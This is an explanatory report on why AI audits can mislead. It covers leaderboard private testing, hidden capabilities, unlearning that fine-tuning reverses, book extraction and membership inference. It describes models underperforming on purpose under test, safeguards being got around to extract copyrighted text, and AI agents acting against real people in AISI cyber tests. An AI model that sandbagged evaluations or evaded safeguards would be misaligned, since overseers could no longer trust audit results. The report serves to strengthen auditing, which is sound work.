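Meta had also tested 27 versions in private on LMArena's main leaderboard in March 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The one model it then made public took second place, according to the conference version of the paper. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data from 2 million votes and found that LMArena let some developers test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score they preferred. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

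Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The two scores lay within each other's margins of error, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out, but a developer that can hide the lower one still benefits from the chance difference.

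LMArena argued more convincingly that this advantage fades, because the luck in a released model's score averages out as the model collects new votes. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect then shrinks towards zero. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but LMArena objected that these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. Their paper also gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

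Private testing also lets developers collect data from the questions that visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the leaderboard's share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added leaderboard data helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

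#### What the leaderboard changed

Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes afterwards. As in the remedy for data forging, the developer has to settle on a model before the votes that count come in. To get a ranking for a model that the public can so far use only on Arena, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be evaluated again.

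Arena still lets developers test multiple versions privately and shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three. Arena also doesn't explain in its policy how it would discover that a released model differed from the tested one. If the weights are public, outsiders can run the released model and compare its answers, but if only the developer can run it, Arena depends largely on the written confirmation.

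## Can an auditor tell a removed ability from a suppressed one?

A capability audit can mislead even if the developer commits to its model before the auditor draws new questions, because a model's test results may not show everything it can do. A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but fail because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or bad luck. Researchers have also found that models can underperform on purpose when tested.

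Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. They rewrite prompts, supply tools, allow many attempts, switch off safeguards and sometimes fine-tune the model. If the model then succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, evaluators know only that their methods did not bring the ability out. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the worst harmful behaviour testers find by trying different inputs is likewise only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

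Repeated failures narrow the range of plausible success rates, but slowly. A model that succeeds in 22% of attempts would still fail 12 in a row about 5% of the time, and an attacker with ten attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the attacker works under the same conditions as the evaluator, but a better prompt could raise the success rate.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures. Partial progress was a better warning sign, because the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on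 average.

Developers word their own findings cautiously. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, a level in its safety framework for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help.

### How much comes back after unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. Developers can use it as a safeguard, but they could also use it to make a model look harmless in an audit.

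Many studies measure unlearning with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The biology questions have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove this biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They then tried to recover it with 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts to bring out the knowledge, and six altered the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its internal calculations. The table shows the original model and four of the eight methods.

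| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

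An auditor with black-box access would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, since the best prompts raised the score by only two points, whereas altering the model raised it by 40. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step added over 25 points. Only TAR resisted these attacks, but its models often could not write fluently, so few developers would want to release one.

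The earlier paper *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also found that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples of material that unlearning was meant to preserve fully restored the hazardous knowledge, whichever unlearning method had suppressed it. Fine-tuning on five samples of the forgotten material nearly undid RMU, one of those methods.

Newer methods suppress knowledge more thoroughly but have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) introduces one that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, but its performance fell after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts. Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods, questions that required combining several facts often brought back more knowledge than direct questions did.

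### Is it recovery or new learning?

Fine-tuning a model on biology teaches it biology, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already knew it. The *BLADE* result is open to this objection because the training used the forgotten facts themselves.

An auditor can avoid the problem by training on text that doesn't contain the missing facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) does this and finds that unlearned models tend to recover the facts anyway, which a model that had never learned them ideally would not. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a likely reason. Most of the internal patterns a model uses to recall a fact also serve other facts. Unlearning a hazardous fact therefore probably disrupts ordinary biological concepts too, and training on other biology text repairs them.

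Auditors can also compare how fast two models learn. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two agreed almost perfectly. When the team then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Similarly, models that had once learned multiplication and division picked them up faster than models that never had.

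This is a serious problem for black-box audits. Before the retraining, the two models gave nearly the same answers on the kinds of text the team compared, so more questions of those kinds would not have told them apart. The ability to use Korean was still latent in one model's weights and absent from the other's. These models had only about 100 million weights, but the argument does not depend on size.

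*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly models learn biology after it has been unlearned or left out of training, using models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to predict such text as well as a normally trained model. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. One trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million, about seven times as many as the unlearned model.

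The test itself can also mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A rise from 25% to 40% after fine-tuning might therefore mean that the model had learned shortcuts like this. Choosing the longest answer can't alone explain the recoveries to between 57% and 71% in Che and colleagues' study. To reduce the effect of shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

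### What resisted recovery

The most durable approach so far is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents without visibly harming unrelated abilities. The models still resisted relearning the material when fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text came from ordinary Wikipedia articles.

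In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The filtering was ten times as robust against hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

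Shilov and colleagues tried a compromise for cases where a filter would miss some of the material. During training, they confined what the model learned from biology text to a small, dedicated part of the network, which they deleted at the end. Relearning the biology then took 92 million tokens, as with the strict filter, but training the model to the same general ability took about 6% more computation.

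A developer with a finished model can use distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's outputs. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted skill and then distilled the result into a network with random starting weights. The new network copied the wanted behaviour but left most of the latent skill behind, and in some cases relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. A variant that needs less computation adds noise to the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. The results were weaker on a larger, ready-made model with 2 billion weights, which lost nearly 5 points on a test of general knowledge. The team suspects it distilled this model on too little data.

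A model that lacks certain knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool might find such a passage itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from answering this way, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt. A capability audit of a product that can search the web therefore has to include the search tool.

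All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and most measured factual knowledge. They don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore a skill such as carrying out a long cyberattack.

### What the auditor needs

A developer can easily exploit the difference between suppression and removal. The developer saves a snapshot of its capable model, weakens a copy with a short unlearning run, and submits the copy. The copy fails the dangerous tasks without deliberately underperforming, whichever questions the auditor draws. After the audit, the developer can fine-tune the ability back or return to the snapshot.

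To test whether an ability was removed or only suppressed, the auditor needs the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model. An auditor who fine-tunes through the developer's interface has to trust the developer to run the training as requested. With the weights, the auditor can run the training independently and can also try pruning the model or altering its internal calculations. *TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks in one toolkit, which would make results easier to compare.

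Fine-tuning is useful to an auditor even if the public will never have access to the weights. In Che and colleagues' study, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 model versions. It did the same on 60 of 65 when compared with prompt attacks that AISI had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave an estimate at least as high as what a clever user might later extract with prompts, though all 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion weights.

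Enough training can teach a model almost anything, so the auditor should also report how much training the recovery took and on what data. Recovery after 100 unrelated examples would be strong evidence of suppression, but recovery after 90 million tokens on the subject would not.

The auditor also needs earlier snapshots of the model. If scores dropped sharply between versions on dangerous biology alone, the auditor would have reason to look for suppression, but an auditor with only the later version can't see the drop. Some methods also require both versions. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information the original and unlearned models still share about the data that was meant to be forgotten, and finds that a significant amount remains.

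*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning to verify that a developer has deleted something, but warns that an attacker who can query both versions could use the same differences to reconstruct the deleted text. Whoever holds the earlier snapshot must therefore keep it secure.

An auditor can use an earlier snapshot to see what the model could do earlier, but not as the control in a test of learning speed. The control would have to be a comparable model that had never learned the subject, and training one at the scale of a leading model would usually be too expensive.

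### What evaluators have been given

Government evaluators already test versions of models with some safeguards removed. In August 2026 AISI said it was common practice to disable developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block forbidden requests, when measuring a model's maximum capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI also tested OpenAI's model with these classifiers off before its public release.

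In December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The cyber safeguards were off for all three models, so the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

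OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so an auditor who treated refusals as a sign of inability would have judged the more capable model to be less dangerous.

Turning off a classifier doesn't reverse anything a model learned in training, so an ability that the developer has suppressed by fine-tuning may stay hidden. This doesn't matter for the Astra models, because they succeeded, but it makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures harder to interpret. It also makes it harder to interpret the results on the hardest "Elite" challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testing partners. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of them, but GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the next level down was 39%, up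 from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tools available during a test also change over time. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls after AI agents used that access to act against real people. The change was sensible, but if a later model fails a task that an earlier one completed with open internet access, the missing tools may be the reason.

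Even the product's name may not identify which version the evaluators tested. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a snapshot from later in training, under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version succeeded 6 times out of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If an audit report named only "Claude Mythos Preview", readers couldn't tell which of these results applied to the model they were using.

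## Can training data be proved after a model is retrained?

A model can also suppress text that it still stores, which makes provenance audits difficult. A chatbot that refuses to recite a passage from a novel, or produces only a loose imitation, may still have the passage stored in its weights.

A writer who suspects that a model was trained on her text can look for three kinds of evidence. The model may reproduce the text word for word, a statistical test may suggest that the text was in the training data, or the developer's records may show that it was. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. But the developer controls its records and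 may not keep them. OpenAI, for example, deleted datasets of books.

### What a model can reproduce

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is the most common way, and means getting the model to output the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. They took overlapping stretches of 100 tokens from each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

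p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Even if every factor is 90%, p is only about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average.

To check that this threshold was strict enough, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in one 2025 novel had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for a probability of 0.1%.

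Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the *Harry Potter* book. But most models had not memorised most books. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, that figure was below 0.4% for every model.

A developer may have trained a model on a book even if little of the book can be extracted. Pythia 12B's training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that contains *Harry Potter*, yet only 0.4% of *Harry Potter* was extractable at the 1% threshold. A high figure for a single passage also doesn't show which copy the developer used, because the passage may appear in other sources. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce Bible verses and part of a speech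 by Barack Obama that one of the tested books quotes.

Commercial chatbots have more safeguards, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted long passages from four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. From the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

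The team told the companies about its results on 9 September. On 29 November, it noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's user interface. Companies routinely retire old models, but the removal meant that an auditor could no longer repeat the test there.

### Restoring recitation by fine-tuning

Meta published Llama-3.1-405B before and after the training that turned it into a chat model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used the two versions to measure how much memorized text that training hid. They gave the model plot summaries, generated 100 answers for each excerpt, and calculated the share of a book's words that the answers reproduced in runs of at least five words.

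The original model reproduced up to 92% of a book, while the chat version reproduced only 10.5% to 24.5%. After researchers fine-tuned the chat version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced 49.7% to 80.3% of the text of books by other authors.

Fine-tuning had the same effect on commercial models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7% of each book, with no match longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the developers' services, so they didn't need the weights.

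The models can't have learned these books from the fine-tuning data, which didn't contain them. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the original training data, so training on them probably reactivated the kind of recall that chat training had suppressed. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning undid the safeguards in Llama 3.1 by changing only a tiny fraction of its weights.

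The coverage figures make the copying look more extensive than it was. When the team fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, many of which could be common phrases. Only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of the text, were in passages of 50 words or more. The evidence is much stronger for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

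Liu and colleagues argue that developers trained on complete pirated copies of books, because 80 of the 81 books they tested appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirate collections. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large collections of web text. But when the team ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% had no match, so the models could have learned many of these passages from ordinary websites.

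Output filters can hide memorised text too. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a "recitation" label and the title of the book. An auditor who sees that label has some evidence that the model was reciting, but a user may see only the empty answer.

Whether a model's weights still contain training text can matter in court even if users never see that text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal at the time. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court found no infringement because the image model did not store its training data.

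As in a capability audit, the auditor should fine-tune the model before treating its failure to reproduce a book as evidence that it wasn't trained on the book. If the developer has trained a new model from scratch without the book, fine-tuning should recover nothing, and the auditor needs a snapshot of the old model to find out what it contained.

### Membership inference

Most texts leave weaker traces than *Harry Potter*. Membership inference tries to detect these by giving a text x a score, s(x), and concluding that it was in the training data if

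s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the auditor sets. A simple score uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. Models usually predict their training data better than other text, so a low loss gives a high score. They also predict clichés and simple prose well, whether or not those exact texts were in the training data.

A better test compares the model with others. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed one called the Likelihood Ratio Attack. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and calculates

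s(x) = P(observed loss | trained with x) / P(observed loss | trained without x)

A score of 10 means that the observed loss is ten times as likely if the text was in the training data as if it was not. Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other texts. Average accuracy can look good even if a test never confidently identifies a training text.

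Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to test how well this attack works on language models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They reported the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With typical training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size and was only 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion weights.

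Training data was easier to detect when the model saw it more than once. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A novel that appears once in a huge training set is therefore hard to detect, even with reference models that an outside auditor could rarely afford to train.

### When the accused rewrites the text

These tests are even less reliable if the developer expects them. Ertan and colleagues imagine a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and offers the result of a membership test as evidence. The developer may have rewritten the text before training on it. The judge can't see the training data and has to decide using a fixed threshold.

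The rewriting method, SAGE, leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. For each passage of prose, it generates three paraphrases and selects the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing few words with the original. A more aggressive version, SAGE-R, also removes the document's structure and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on original or rewritten texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then ran eight membership tests with the original texts, plus a control that never queried the model. The table shows the range of results across the five sources.

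| Measure | Original text | SAGE | SAGE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of the eight tests | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
| AUC of the strongest test | 0.84–0.92 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Training texts detected, at a 1% false-positive rate | 4–6% | 2–3% | 1–2% |

Even on the original text, the average test detected at most 6% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, so a positive result was at most about six times as likely for a training text as for another text. Where SAGE-R cut detection to 1%, a positive result was equally likely for both and would not help the judge distinguish them.

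These results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. When the team fine-tuned all the weights, the tests still reached an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. Ertan and colleagues argue that rewriting shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable, which weakens the tests as evidence but doesn't make them useless.

The team also tried to show that the model still learned the content of the rewritten texts. Other language models gave its answers an average score of 52.8 after SAGE and 49.1 after SAGE-R, compared with 49.5 after training on the originals. But the model scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning, so this measure barely distinguishes a model that learned the content from one that didn't.

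The experiment used text that had been rewritten before training, so it doesn't show whether a developer could hide the original text by retraining a model that had already learned it. A developer that still had the earlier base model could train that model on paraphrases instead, and an auditor with access only to the new model would have to work under the conditions in the table.

### The missing comparison model

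Even if a test gives a high score, the judge needs to know how often it would accuse a developer that had not used the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define this false-positive rate as

FPR = P(s(x) > τ | model trained without x)

The probability is over repeated training runs of the same model on all of its training data except x. Researchers can estimate it for small models they train themselves. For a commercial model, outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the training runs even if they did.

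Some researchers instead test the model on texts it can't have been trained on, such as articles published after its training data ended. These articles mention new events and people, so the model may predict them worse than older articles even if it was trained on neither. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike. But the developer may have last collected articles from that source months before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data.

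Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine J.K. Rowling picking her hero's name at random, when she could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of her books would still predict the published version better, because websites, reviews and fan fiction mention Harry Potter and not Leo Osborne. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on her books.

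*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found a related weakness in membership tests, which often wrongly flagged samples that closely resembled training samples. An accused developer could use these errors to discredit an auditor in court.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial answer. Its method identifies a set of texts as training data, with a guaranteed limit on the expected share of false identifications, but does not prove that any single text was used. Such guarantees usually require comparison texts that are known to be outside the training data but are otherwise similar, which Zhang and colleagues think outsiders will struggle to find.

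An author who plans ahead can avoid the need for a comparison model. Before publishing a web page, she picks one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random and hides it in the page's code. Later she ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model was trained without her string, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N candidates is at most

k / N

A place in the top ten would therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The calculation works because she chose the string at random and nobody has a reason to copy it elsewhere. The method can't help with books already in circulation, and a developer might delete hidden strings when cleaning its data.

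Watermarks spread a similar signal through the visible text, for example by favouring certain words. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a 73.4% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for a model with 7 billion weights, when 10% of the training data was watermarked. No single author supplies 10% of the data for a leading model, so this result is more relevant to fine-tuning on a small collection.

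Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction of a long passage as proof that a model was trained on it, because a model trained without the passage would almost never produce it by chance. Fine-tuning a chat model until it reproduces training text again can therefore provide better evidence than a membership test.

### Checking the developer's training records

An auditor who can see the developer's records doesn't have to infer the training data from the model's behaviour, but does have to check that the records are genuine. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to do this, originally so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. It involves four steps:

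1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, and records which data it used between these checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks a checkpoint and repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data.
3. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's next checkpoint. They never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
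4. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the verifier accepts that stretch.

A dishonest developer can exploit the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to invent checkpoints so close together that every step passes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that checking shorter stretches of training defeated that attack, but they developed others that needed less computation and worked under many settings. For example, the verifier saved computation by checking only the largest changes in the weights, so a developer could steer it towards stretches that would pass. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

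In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set the harder goal of catching a developer that lies about its data and has plenty of computing power. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. To stop the developer from inventing a dataset that fits the finished weights, the protocol hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different order.

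The verifier then uses a temporary effect of training. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

If the records are accurate, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the text's recorded place in the training order. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training computation, plus whatever is needed to repeat any suspicious stretches of training.

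The team tested the checks on GPT-2, a small language model, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The checks exposed invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and stretches where the developer had skipped some of the data it listed. The memorisation test can't reveal data the developer secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test, but repeating the affected stretch of training revealed the additions when they were large enough.

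A single novel would probably go undetected, because at about 130,000 tokens it would make up roughly one part in 68,000 of that training set. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common way of training chatbots in which the data doesn't exist in advance.

Newer schemes use zero-knowledge proofs, so the developer doesn't have to hand over its data and weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that a model was fine-tuned from a public starting model on a committed dataset. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours if proved one after another. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proof doesn't cover what the starting model had already learned, which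 could include the disputed book.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to several families of language models. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test. The same order protects against forged training data.

### Why weights cannot prove that data is gone

Suppose a developer promises to remove a book from its model and gives an auditor the new weights. The auditor can show that the book is still there by extracting it, but failing to extract it doesn't prove that it is gone, just as failing to elicit a dangerous ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

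The claim is also about the model's history, which the weights don't record. Different datasets can in principle lead to the same weights, or to weights too similar for a verifier to tell apart. The same file could therefore come from a training run that included the book or from one that didn't. Choi and colleagues require a valid proof to rule out a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training, so they constrain the starting weights and the order of the data. Without these constraints, a developer could hide all the training by declaring the finished weights to be its random starting weights. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers forged training records for small networks to support false claims about the training data.

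A developer could make a stronger case that a model was not trained on a particular book by committing to a dataset and letting the auditor search it for the book. The developer would then train a new model from random weights, under a protocol that lets the auditor check which data was used. This would mean paying for another full training run, and a small secret addition to the data could still escape the checks. A search for the book's exact words would also miss a paraphrase. If the developer started from the old weights instead, the auditor would have to check what data those weights were trained on too.

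### Tracing one model to another

A developer may also have obtained the data indirectly, by building on someone else's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for this using the order in which the first developer, Alice, trained on her data. Models tend to memorize recent training data better than older data. If a second developer, Bob, built his model from Alice's, it may still predict the later part of her data slightly better than the earlier part.

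Alice shuffled her data at random before training, and an independent model has no connection with that order. If the real order fits Bob's model better than every one of, say, 999 random reshufflings, the chance of that result with an independent model is at most 1 in 1,000. This avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection, because the false-positive rate follows from Alice's own shuffling and she doesn't need to train a comparison model. She does need a trustworthy record of the order, and either access to Bob's model or enough text it has produced.

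The guarantee limits false accusations, but the test can still miss copies. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorization of a piece of training text fades as training continues, so heavy retraining would probably weaken the signal. An investigator with access to both sets of weights can also compare them directly, a technique that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list along with model fingerprints. This comparison should work best when the second developer has made only light changes.

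Bob could also train a new network on the outputs of Alice's model without copying any weights. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, warn that after several rounds of such training, any remaining overlap with a copyrighted work could look like coincidence. They propose a legal presumption against the later developers, who can best document where their data came from.

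Similar behaviour is weak evidence that one model derives from another. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from three companies, yet Liu and colleagues found that they had memorised largely the same words in the same books. This is probably because their developers used much of the same training data.

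## Is the model in use the one that was audited?

A company can change its model after an audit and keep the old name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit result stays accurate by running the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five developers.

Acting as a venture capital fund, each model received a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. In the main comparisons, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's university and name changed. The name suggested a gender and an origin. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

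The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. By September 2026, Google had shut down one of them, Mistral had retired another, and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models, had stopped offering a third through the type of access Facchini had used. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, but its preferences had shifted. The table gives five of the nine effects Facchini measured. Each figure is the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

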